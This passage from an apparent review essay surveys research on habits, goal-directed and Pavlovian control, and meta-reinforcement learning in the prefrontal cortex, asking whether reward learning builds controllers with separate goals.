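de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect, with 304 people in all. An effect as large as the one in 2009 would have given them an 80% chance of success with only 16 people. Two of the experiments copied the snack task closely. The others used foot pedals that prevented a shock or a loud noise, and keys that earned points. In the table, a Bayes factor above 1 means that the data fit a model without an effect of training better than a model with one.

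| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.8 |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.7 |
| Earning points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 4.0 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.7 |

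In the noise experiment, the only one with a factor below 1, the people with the most training adjusted at least as well as those with less. In New York, the three-day group had pressed an average of 8,642 times and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet both cut back similarly on the unwanted snack. People still made some presses for unwanted outcomes, but longer training did not reliably increase them. The original experiment took place in a noisy and perhaps stressful scanner, which might have made habits more likely to show.

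A failure to adjust can also come from weak planning. De Wit and colleagues report that, in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, failures on the points task were associated with poor knowledge of which response earned which outcome. A strong habit would suggest a link between failures and knowledge of which response belonged to which picture, but there was no such link.

Perhaps people form habits but have time to overrule them. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (2019) by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. Twenty-two people practised pressing a particular key for each of four unfamiliar letters, 4,000 times over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the letters. Working at their own pace, people learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials,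 about as many as the 40 they needed after minimal practice.

In the last stage, people had to press a key in time with the fourth of four tones, and the letter appeared 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. When they had about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often pressed the old key. During the first 300 milliseconds in which an accurate response was possible, old-key errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice. A second group of 14 people practised 20,000 times over 20 days, and their rate of these errors was 10 percentage points higher than the four-day group's.

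Hardwick and colleagues explain the errors by proposing that people prepare the old and new responses at the same time, and that the old one is ready first. Suppose the old response is ready after 350 milliseconds and the new one replaces it after 500. A person who has to move at 400 milliseconds presses the old key, but would press the new one if allowed to wait until 600. Practice makes the old response ready sooner, which lengthens the period in which people can press the old key by mistake. This model fitted the data better than a model without a habit for 17 of the 22 people, and for all 14 in the longer experiment. It could also explain de Wit and colleagues' results, since their participants may have prepared the old response and then held it back.

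However, swapping keys and devaluing an outcome can give different answers. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared them directly. As people got more time to prepare, habitual responses became rarer when the keys had been swapped but more common when an outcome had lost its value. One possible reason is that the goal-directed response in the devaluation test is to withhold a press, so someone too rushed to press at all looks goal-directed. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which people who press for a snack look habitual but may be acting for a goal because they still partly want it after the procedure.

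Some newer tasks do produce habits. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a phone game in daily life, and those with longer training were less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players, who had collected more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in a session of about an hour. The researchers had to exclude roughly half the participants in one version and about 30% in another, and they have not yet checked whether the task predicts habits in daily life. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026), 60 people made choices that either matched or conflicted with a practised sequence of movements, which let the researchers measure goal-directed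 and habitual control at the same time.

There is now good evidence that practice makes people prepare old responses automatically. The evidence is weaker that practice alone makes people keep working for something they no longer want, which is the finding that would make a habit look like a separate goal.

### What a habit stores

On the cached-value account, a habit is a stored model-free value for an action. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, a 2021 editorial, notes that this account fits the classic findings well, since both describe behaviour that depends on past rewards rather than present needs. The evidence from individual people fits less well. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which measures of model-free learning did not predict who would fail a devaluation test. In the phone-game study, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour.

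Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits store no value. In their account, taking an action in a situation makes an animal more likely to repeat it there, whether or not the action was rewarded. Reward matters at the start because it leads the animal to choose the same action often enough to form a habit. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues tested this idea in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) by varying how often people made a response independently of how much it was worth. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and their strength had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

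A value-free habit needs a teaching signal other than the reward prediction error. The proposed signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation had predicted it:

action prediction error = action taken − action predicted

Here "action taken" is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it did not. If a tone predicts a left turn with strength 0.2 and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.8. Adding a tenth of the error raises the prediction to 0.28, and the calculation does not use reward.

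Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a signal of this kind in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). The mice heard a burst of tones and went to one side for water if the tones were mostly low and to the other if they were mostly high. In the tail of the striatum, the rearmost part, dopamine rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere. The rise shrank as the mice learned which movement went with which sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, which made the same movement less predictable. Rewards larger or smaller than expected did not change it, although they changed dopamine in the ventral striatum.

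The researchers then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a side. This did not affect the current choice, but over the session the mice became more likely to choose that side when they heard similar sounds. Stimulating the tail when the outcome arrived had no such effect, and the mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation. The dopamine thus strengthened a link between sound and movement without making anything more attractive.

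Such a system cannot learn the task by itself. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a value-free learner that started out choosing at random never improved. When it was paired with a reward-trained actor and critic, the combined system learned faster than the actor and critic alone. Once the choices became consistent, repetition strengthened them, and the value-free part gradually took over. The mice showed a similar shift: switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum did little early in training and had a consistent, growing effect only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

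Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that a value-free habit stores long-term value indirectly, because the animal first repeated the action in pursuit of reward. In the corresponding region of the primate brain, such links between stimuli and actions persist for more than 100 days without reinforcement. In models, links trained by action prediction errors survive a change in the outcome's value, but the connection to outcome devaluation is still mainly theoretical. The same part of the mouse striatum also responds to threats such as a puff of air, and it is unclear how the two functions are related.

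In the chunking account, a habit is part of a larger plan. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that practice joins single actions into a sequence, which a goal-directed process then selects as a unit. For example, someone who wants to read a message decides to unlock the phone, then swipes and enters six digits without deciding on each action separately. If this is right, when the first action is habitual, the second should be too. They used a two-stage decision task in people to test this prediction against a model in which the brain chooses between habit and planning again at every step.

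*Hierarchical Action Control* uses chunking to argue against value-free habits. Rats stay sensitive to devaluation when they perform a whole practised sequence, which suggests that the outcome's current value still influences whether they start it. But both accounts could be right, each about a different stage. Repetition could join the movements together while a goal determines when they begin, which would explain why someone with a new passcode keeps entering the old one to reach messages they want to read.

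### An unwanted goal, or no goal?

The four tests suggest that an overtrained rat can press for food it now avoids without any part of it still wanting the food. Habits pass the learning test, at least where reward led the animal to repeat the action, and the lesion experiments show a fair degree of separation. But habits fail the target and prediction tests, because neither a cached value nor a value-free link from a situation to a movement represents the food. A chunk may serve a target, but the target belongs to the process that launched the chunk.

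In a field experiment reviewed by de Wit and colleagues, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but in a meeting room the strength of the habit did not predict how much they ate. If the habit pursued popcorn as a goal, its strength should have predicted eating in both places. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) describes a similar dependence in rats, whose presses depended on a particular signal and continued after the food had lost its value. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) conclude from a wider review that settings, times of day and preceding actions can trigger habits without first activating a goal.

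Suppose a person has learned that one key earns popcorn and another earns M&Ms. Seeing a picture that used to accompany popcorn makes them favor the popcorn key. De Wit and colleagues report that this bias persists in both rats and people after the food has lost its value, even with little training. The brain must connect the picture with popcorn in particular, so the person acts towards a particular outcome without wanting it. This is closer to an unwanted goal than an ordinary habit is. Still, the thought of popcorn could trigger a press of the key it has usually accompanied, without any prediction that pressing will produce popcorn. It would be better evidence of a goal if the person switched to a new key after learning, without the picture present, that the old one no longer worked.

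### Could many habits add up to a goal?

Someone who thinks the brain learns goal-directed subsystems might reply that we should look at sets of habits rather than single ones, because a large enough set could steer an animal to the same outcome from many starting points. For example, a person might live at one of a town's 25 street corners and have a fixed response at each of the other 24. If the responses are right, the person gets home from anywhere in town, even after a detour. Someone watching would reasonably say that the person was trying to get home.

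In Drummond and Niv's example, the difference appears when the person moves house, because all 24 habits still lead to the old address. Covering every possible home in advance would take 25 sets of 24 responses, or 600 in all, and the person would still need a way to select the right set.

Habits can also respond to conditions inside the body. A rat that had often had access to the lever both when hungry and when full could learn to press only when hungry. It would then pass a poorly controlled devaluation test without representing the food at all. This explanation doesn't fit Adams and Dickinson's rats, which had no history of pressing for a food after it had made them ill. In de Wit and colleagues' points task, a different pair of coins lost its value in each of four blocks, and people still responded mostly to the pictures that led to valuable coins. Previously learned responses could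 hardly have covered all those combinations.

The reply is stronger if the habits share an internal signal. Suppose the response at every street corner depended on one pattern of activity that represented the destination, and changing that pattern redirected all the responses, even towards a house the person had never walked to. The pattern would be a target under the target test, even if the responses that used it were called habits. (How learned influences come to share targets also has to be explained in shard theory, which describes human values as sets of such influences on behaviour.) In the devaluation experiments, animals with a damaged medial striatum, which have to rely more on the habit system, stop adjusting when the outcome changes. These experiments do not reveal a shared signal within that system.

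Kool and colleagues (2018) suggest that habits can also drive the selection of goals. They give the example of a person who checks the traffic report out of habit before leaving work. The habit starts the search, but finding a station that carries the report may take some planning. Similarly, a slow file might trigger the goal of finding out whether anyone has written. The person would pursue that goal flexibly, even on a borrowed computer, although it came only from habit.

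## Does the brain hold several controllers with different aims?

The lesion experiments suggest that an undamaged rat has both a habit controller and a goal-directed one available. When a lever earns unwanted food, the two can prompt different responses, but the rat can only press the lever or leave it alone.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain relies on whichever controller is more certain. They treated habits as model-free and goal-directed actions as model-based. In their model, each controller has a distribution of possible values for each action, and a smaller variance means greater certainty. For each action, the model uses the average value from the more certain controller, and it is more likely to choose actions with higher values. Uncertainty here means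 ignorance, not risk. If a lever pays out half the time and a rat has learned this exactly, the rat cannot tell whether the next press will bring food, but it is certain of the lever's value.

The controllers have different sources of uncertainty. A model-based controller uses experience efficiently, because one new observation about what leads to what changes its estimates for every earlier action. But long calculations are prone to error, which the model represents by adding noise at each step of look-ahead. A model-free controller only looks up a number, so it avoids this noise, but a reward affects its values for earlier actions slowly, as with the light and the juice in the temporal-difference example. Neither controller's estimates ever become completely certain, because the world may change and old observations gradually become less relevant.

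In simulations, the model-based controller's estimates were more certain early in training, so the simulated rat pressed the lever less for devalued food. After long training, the model-free controller's estimates became more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not for going to the food tray, which is one step away. When two actions earned two different foods, the rat had less experience of each, and the model-based estimates remained more certain even for the lever press. Published experiments had already shown this pattern, though there was less evidence about the tray. Some later results fit less well. Iguchi and colleagues' rats were insensitive to devaluation after only two days, when the model-based estimates should have been more certain.

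The theory also offers a new explanation for the rats that had to taste sugar again after their illness before they worked less for it. Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest that the second tasting made the model-based estimate more certain, so that it overrode the stored value, rather than teaching the rats that they disliked the sugar. If so, rats with a disabled habit system should work less for the sugar even without the second tasting.

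A controller's estimate can have a low variance and still be out of date. Suppose that after the illness the model-based value of pressing is 0.1, with a variance of 0.02, while the stored value is still 0.8, with a variance of 0.01. The rat presses because the stored value has the lower variance. That variance is low because the value is based on hundreds of presses, but all of them came before the illness. Daw, Niv and Dayan describe both controllers as pursuing "identical rational ends", since both estimate the chance of eventually getting a valued outcome. Some economists have instead described such conflicts as an impulsive, emotional system interfering with a rational one.

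### The two-step task

A devaluation test usually changes an outcome's value once. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that poses a similar challenge on every trial. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, a person first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. The choice led to one of two colored screens, say pink and blue, each with two more options that might pay a coin. A led to the pink screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen 30% of the time, and B did the reverse. These odds stayed fixed, but each option's chance of paying a coin drifted between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

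Suppose a person chooses A, lands on the blue screen by the rare route and wins a coin. For simplicity, give each screen a single value, start every value at 0.5, and let each outcome move a value 40% of the way towards 1 for a coin or 0 for nothing. The coin raises the value of the blue screen to 0.7. A model-based chooser combines this with the odds of reaching each screen:

value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

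value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

The model-based chooser switches to B, which leads to the blue screen more reliably. A model-free chooser ignores the route and raises A's stored value from 0.5 to 0.7. B's value stays at 0.5, so the model-free chooser picks A again.

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free values of A and B | Model-based values of A and B | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
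|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common route, coin | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.56 | A | A |
| Rare route, coin | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.64 | A | B |
| Common route, no coin | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.36, 0.44 | B | B |
| Rare route, no coin | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.44, 0.36 | B | A |

People's choices fell between the two patterns. They were more likely to repeat a choice that had led to a coin, but this also depended on the route. The coin had a clear effect in 14 of the 17 people and the route in 10, with seven people showing both effects. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that takes a weighted average of the two controllers' values. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. In the example, these weights give A a value of about 0.65 and B about 0.55, so a typical person would lean towards repeating A.

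Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains and found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected both model-based and model-free values, although they had expected purely model-free signals. People whose choices were more model-based had more model-based signals. The scans cannot show whether dopamine carried the model-based part of the signal. The researchers suggest that planning may help train the model-free controller, which would then store the planned choices and carry them out later without planning. If they are right, the two controllers exchange information during learning, even though animals can still use one after damage to the other.

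### How the brain might decide between controllers

Daw and colleagues treated the weights as constant for each person. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, looked for a process that adjusts them. They estimated the model-free system's reliability from its reward prediction errors and the model-based system's from its state prediction errors, which measure how unexpected the situation after an action is. If a person gives the blue screen a probability of 0.3 and it appears, the state prediction error is 0.7. In their model, the system with the more reliable predictions gets more control.

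The researchers found signals for both reliabilities, and for the comparison between them, in two regions of the human prefrontal cortex. When the model assigned more control to planning, connectivity between these regions and areas involved in model-free valuation decreased. The brain may therefore shift control to planning by restraining the model-free system. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* adds causal evidence. Excitatory and inhibitory electrical stimulation over one of these prefrontal regions, on the left side, shifted people's balance between the two kinds of learning in opposite directions. In rats, damage to the infralimbic cortex, another prefrontal area, restores goal-directed control after habits have taken over, so this area may also help arbitrate.

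The proposal has since grown to cover more than two controllers. *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* (2021) describes the brain as having many expert systems, including some that learn from other people, each of which proposes a strategy. Control depends on how reliable each expert's predictions are, with some preference for simpler experts. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* adds "nonexperts", such as a bias towards a particular action, which could take over when learning or calculation would require too much time and energy.

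Choosing by reliability makes sense if the experts are estimating the same thing. But a controller aimed at a different outcome could predict that outcome perfectly, and the arbitrator would then give it control. This kind of arbitrator can choose between ways of getting reward, but not between different aims.

### Did people misunderstand the task?

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that much of the apparent model-free influence comes from confusion. With more detailed instructions, people made mostly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. An early report on the work, Feher da Silva and Hare's *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes two versions of the task, with 21 and 24 participants, that used stories about magic carpets and spaceships to explain the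 rare transitions.

Hare and Feher da Silva also showed that someone who plans with a wrong model of the task can look like a mixture of the two systems. For example, a person might miss the instruction that the odds are fixed and take a rare transition as a sign that the routes have swapped. If this person chooses A, unexpectedly reaches the blue screen and wins a coin, they choose A again because they expect it to lead back to blue. If they win nothing there, they switch to B. The person planned these choices, but they match the model-free column of the table.

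Model-free strategies can also be mistaken for model-based ones. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed in simulations that this can happen under certain conditions, and *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that relatively small changes to the task can cause it. For instance, a person could store the rule "after a coin on the blue screen, choose B" and follow it without calculating anything.

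Better understanding of a task does seem to make people plan more, as Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant of human model-based action*. But people can also know the structure and not use it. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) found signs of this knowledge in the mouse movements of people whose choices didn't reflect it. People may have little reason to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task paid hardly any extra money for planning. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, report that the demands of the environment guide people's choice of strategy.

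*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reported another mixed result, an average model-based weight of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 in people with alcohol use disorder. But a confused planner could produce a weight like this, so more such results will not settle the dispute. Studies of brain damage in rats are still better evidence that the controllers can be separated.

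In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn accept that the two-way split has been useful but argue that it can distort the questions researchers ask. The striatal signals in the two-step task give some support to this worry. If planning helps train a stored value, the brain uses that value in a model-free way even though it is partly model-based in origin.

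Neither side of this dispute implies that people have controllers with separate goals. If Hare and Feher da Silva are right, people in the two-step task have mostly one controller, and if Daw and colleagues are right, they have two that learn from the same coins.

### Pigeons that peck away their food

A clearer conflict appears in Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome that does not depend on what the animal does. Besides salivating, the animal can also approach, peck or gnaw. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026) describes how Brown and Jenkins (1968) lit a small key on the wall shortly before giving pigeons grain. The birds did not have to peck the key to get grain, but 68 of 70 pecked it at some point in 160 trials.

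Williams and Williams (1969) then ran trials in which a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed only if the pigeon had not pecked the key. All ten birds that began under this rule started pecking, and nine persisted. Other birds, which had previously earned grain by pecking, pecked only slightly less under the new rule and continued for more than 1,000 trials. The grain could not have been rewarding the pecks, because a peck always cancelled it.

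Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared trials in which pecking a red key cancelled the grain with trials in which grain arrived whether or not the pigeons pecked a white key. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference, but they still pecked the red key. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, describe another experiment, in which the pigeons could also peck a second lit key without losing the grain. They mostly pecked that key, and they quickly switched when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles.

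The pecks may come from two processes. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams found that consequences affected how often pigeons made long pecks but not short ones. They attributed the short pecks to the pigeon's normal feeding movements. *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973) reports an experiment in which one key color signaled food, another signaled an electric shock, and a peck would prevent either. The pigeons pecked when the color signaled food, and so lost the food, but did not peck when it signaled a shock, and so received the shock. In both cases, their response matched what the color predicted but led to the worse outcome.

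Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, model this conflict with three learned values. The value of withholding a peck approaches 1, the value of pecking approaches 0, and v is the average reward the pigeon gets when the key lights up. The Pavlovian controller adds a bonus for pecking that grows with v, and a weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets its influence:

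preference for withholding = (1 − ω) × (value of withholding − value of pecking) − ω × v

The model turns this preference into a probability, and a preference of 0 makes pecking and withholding equally likely. At one setting of the model, a simulated pigeon with ω at 0.2 ends up withholding on about 95% of trials, and one with ω at 0.8 on only about 38%. The conflict can persist because the grain the pigeon gets for withholding makes the light a better predictor of food, so the light attracts more pecks. Pecking brings no grain, so the attraction then weakens and the pigeon withholds more often.

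Sign-tracking means approaching a cue that predicts reward, and goal-tracking means approaching the place where the reward will arrive. Rats lick and gnaw a lever that slides out before food, but sniff and paw one that comes before rewarding brain stimulation. They approach a light that predicts food, but when a clicking sound predicts food, they approach the food cup. Rats also differ in whether they mostly approach the lever or the food cup.

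Such differences might explain why Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both results in a model by giving the cue-driven system a weight of 0.9 in one group of simulated pigeons and 0.2 in the other. They suggest that the earlier pigeons were mainly sign-trackers and the later ones goal-trackers. But they chose the weights by hand, and the two experiments used slightly different procedures, so this is only a possible explanation.

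Similar problems occur in other species. Dayan and colleagues describe animals that Keller and Marian Breland trained to drop an object into a chute for food. The animals did this at first but later had trouble letting go of it. In another experiment, chicks could not learn to run away from food to reach it. Many people also have difficulty learning to hold still for a reward, according to research that Lesaint and colleagues cite. Sign-tracking could make a lit phone hard to ignore, although people start most phone checks without an alert.

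### Does the Pavlovian controller have its own goal?

The Pavlovian controller passes the separation test fairly well, because it keeps producing pecks while the pigeon learns from their bad consequences. It only partly passes the learning test. The pigeon learns that the light predicts food, but the response of approaching and pecking comes largely from evolution. The controller fails the prediction test, because the peck does not depend on a prediction of what pecking will achieve.

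It is harder to say whether the Pavlovian controller has a target. Dayan and colleagues argue that the controllers share their goals, and that the Pavlovian one has only a few rigid actions, mostly approach and withdrawal, for pursuing them. Another possible view is that the Pavlovian controller aims at contact with the light or food, while the rest of the pigeon aims at eating. In support of shared goals, Dayan and colleagues point out that animals will learn to press a lever to turn on a light that used to accompany food. Both controllers therefore attach value to the light, but the Pavlovian one favors approaching it once it is on, while the other favors actions that turn it on.

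Dayan and colleagues also cite the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs with food on the far side of a curved fence. A dog released well away from the food ran around the fence and ate the food, but one released close to it ran straight towards it and failed to reach it. A controller that represented reaching the food as a target and predicted the results of its actions should have taken the dog around the fence from both places. The failure near the food looks more like direct attraction than the pursuit of a separate goal.

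### Different computations and different goals

Two controllers can favor opposite actions and still serve the same reward. One way to tell whether they do is to ask if the conflict would last after plenty of new experience in a stable environment. If a rat kept pressing a lever for food it now disliked, and received that food, the stored value of pressing would fall and the conflict would end. Experimenters withhold food during a devaluation test to prevent this learning. If the controllers had different goals, more experience would make each better at pursuing its own, and the conflict would remain.

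The pigeons' conflict lasts for more than 1,000 trials, so an outdated value cannot fully explain it. But the part that resists change is the link between expecting food and pecking, which is largely innate. Sign-tracking is therefore good evidence that a brain can contain a controller that keeps the animal from reward it could earn, but poor evidence that reward learning can build such a controller.

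Reward learning could produce a lasting conflict between controllers if it trained them on different signals, such as signals that discount delayed rewards at different rates. The evidence for the dual-controller theory does not test this, because both controllers in that theory receive the same reward.

Stale values can also lead to new behaviour. Daw, Niv and Dayan cite evidence that animals will learn a new response to produce a stimulus, such as a light, that used to signal food, even after the food has lost its value. This looks more like an independent goal than an overtrained lever press does, because the animal learns a new action instead of just repeating an old one.

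A stored value could still explain the lever pressing. If the light has kept its value, its appearance produces a positive prediction error that strengthens whatever the animal has just done, even if the animal doesn't represent the light as a target. An experimenter could test for a target by disconnecting the lever and offering a different way to turn on the light. If the animal understood the new arrangement and used it before the light had rewarded the new action, a stored value for pressing the lever would not explain the switch. Even then, the desire for the light might not last, because the light's value should fall a little each time nothing worthwhile followed it, unless something else maintained that value.

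## Does reward learning build a second learning algorithm in the prefrontal cortex?

An animal that relied on stored values would need many trials to learn that a light no longer led to food. With the right practice, animals can learn much faster. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered a piece of food. After six trials he replaced both objects. The monkeys were slow to settle on the correct object in the early rounds, but after long practice they made no mistakes beyond the first trial. They kept choosing the first object they lifted if it had food under it, and otherwise switched to the other.

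Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, point out that AI systems needed the equivalent of thousands of hours of play to master video games, while a person can grasp the basics of a new game in minutes. With colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, they proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex until it can learn by itself. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow reward learning produces a second, faster learning process inside the network it trains. If this happens in brains, then reward learning builds more than habits and predictions, and some writers on AI have interpreted the result as a mesa-optimiser in the human brain.

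### Learning with fixed connections

The proposal treats the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the striatum and thalamus as a recurrent neural network. The units in such a network pass activity back to one another, so its response to an input also depends on earlier inputs. Its weights, the strengths of the connections between units, correspond to synapses.

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained a simulated network of this kind on two-armed bandit problems. On each trial, the network chose left or right and might receive a reward. Its next input included its last choice and reward. The chances of reward stayed the same within each problem but changed between problems. During training, an actor-critic algorithm adjusted the weights using reward prediction errors, which is the role the theory gives to dopamine.

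The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems. It still tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for bandit problems. Since the training algorithm was no longer changing the weights, this learning had to come from the changing activity of the units.

A single unit shows how this can work. Suppose that each time the network chooses left, the unit updates its activity like this:

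new activity = 0.8 × old activity + 0.2 × reward

If the activity starts at 0.5 and the left arm gives a reward of 1, the activity rises to 0.6. A second reward raises it to 0.68, and an unrewarded trial then lowers it to about 0.54. The activity is a running estimate of the left arm's reward, and it moves a fifth of the way towards each new outcome. Reward learning makes the same kind of update to a stored value, but here the weights, 0.8 and 0.2, are fixed and only the activity changes.

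Training favors weights like these because a network with a fixed preference can't do well. If one arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the better arm is on the left in half of the problems, a network that always chooses left gets a reward on 50% of trials. It can do better only if its choices depend on what has happened so far in the current problem.

The learned algorithm can also differ from the one that trained it. In one version, the two arms' chances of reward always added up to 1, so a failure on the left arm was evidence that the right arm was better. A network trained on these problems found the better arm faster than one trained on unrelated arms. The actor-critic algorithm that trained the network did not contain this shortcut, since it adjusts weights the same way in every task.

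### Comparisons with people and monkeys

Wang and Kurth-Nelson compared their networks with people in an experiment by Timothy Behrens and colleagues. The participants chose between two options whose chances of reward were stable in some periods and kept changing in others. They learned faster in the changeable periods, which is the right way to adapt. Suppose a person's estimate for an option is 0.8 when its true chance of reward drops to 0.2. After five trials with that option, a learning rate of 0.1 leaves the estimate at about 0.55 on average, while a rate of 0.4 brings it down to about 0.25. But when the chances are stable, the higher rate makes the person overreact to bad luck, since one failure lowers a correct estimate of 0.75 to 0.45. In brain scans, activity in part of the cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, tracked how changeable the rewards were.

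The network trained on 40,000 episodes of 200 trials each, with different amounts of change. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson tested it with frozen weights, it also learned faster in the changeable periods, and about 37% of its units tracked whether the period was stable or changeable. The training algorithm's learning rate was 0.00005, while the rates the researchers estimated from the trained network's choices were thousands of times larger. This comparison gives only a loose idea of how different the two processes are, because the training rate scales changes to weights and the other rates scale changes to an estimate of reward.

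Another simulation used a version of the two-step task in which each first choice led to its usual second stage 80% of the time. One second stage gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, with a 2.5% chance on each trial that the two might swap. After training, the network's choices followed the model-based pattern, as rats' choices had in an earlier experiment. Its reward prediction errors also closely matched those of a model-based algorithm, with no sign of a separate model-free part, whereas the people in Daw and colleagues' study showed a mixture of the two.

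So a model-free training process can produce behaviour that looks model-based. This could explain why dopamine signals in animals often reflect knowledge of a task. In an experiment with two monkeys, only one of two targets brought juice at any time, and the targets sometimes swapped roles. After a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other target before the monkey had tried it again. The simulated network reproduced this effect because its estimate of value, which is used to calculate the prediction error, already reflected the rule.

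However, a few stored rules can produce the same pattern on the two-step task, as Akam, Costa and Dayan had warned, so the result doesn't show that the network worked out the consequences of its choices.

Harlow's task was harder for the networks, which had to find the pictures on a simulated screen and turn towards one of them. Only 14 of 50 networks reached the best possible performance, after about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies of the task. These 14 could learn from a single trial with pictures they had never seen. A monkey's brain starts with a visual system and much other structure, so the simulation is better evidence that reward can produce one-trial learning than of how much training that takes.

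The theory also suggests that dopamine, besides changing synapses, might signal to the prefrontal cortex that a reward has just arrived. In one experiment, rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a lever that sometimes gave a large one. Blocking dopamine when a lever gave a reward made the rats choose that lever less often, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever gave no reward made them choose it more. Wang and Kurth-Nelson got similar shifts in their network, with its weights frozen, by altering the prediction error it received as an input. This explanation fits effects that appear within a session. It is less convincing for Steinberg and colleagues' rats, which still went to the reward port faster a day after the stimulation, because activity alone would probably not last that long.

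### Blocking plasticity in mice

If the theory is right, changes to synapses should matter while an animal is becoming a better learner and much less once it is an expert. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this in mice that licked one of two spouts for water. One spout was more likely to be loaded with water on each trial (for example, 60% versus 10%), and the chances changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice became better at using recent rewards to decide where to lick.

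To block plasticity, the researchers gave neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex a light-sensitive protein that stops synapses from strengthening but leaves earlier changes in place. They shone light into the area for three seconds after every choice. In other mice, they used light to silence the area altogether on some trials.

| What the researchers did in the orbitofrontal cortex | When | Mice | Result |
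|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the strengthening of synapses | All 30 training sessions | 5, and 5 controls | Slower improvement and weaker use of past rewards |
| Blocked the strengthening of synapses | Every other session, after training | 5 | No detectable change |
| Silenced the area | About 13% of trials, after training | 6, and 5 controls | Past rewards largely stopped guiding the choice on those trials |

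The mice with blocked plasticity did about as well as the controls for the first five days and then fell behind. This suggests that the block affected improvement across sessions, not the ability to lick or the desire for water. Expert mice could keep adjusting their choices from trial to trial without new strengthening of these synapses, but they needed activity in the same area to do so. When the researchers silenced the area, the mice still made choices but relied more on a bias towards one side.

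Hattori and colleagues also followed the same neurons across training. Signals about the value of the mouse's last choice and about the total value of both sides grew stronger, and the pattern of activity that carried them became more stable. The way the mice used past rewards stabilized at the same time. Networks trained on the task showed similar changes, although they also learned to alternate between the spouts. Alternating earns more water because water, once loaded, stays at the spout until the mouse collects it, but the mice did not take advantage of this.

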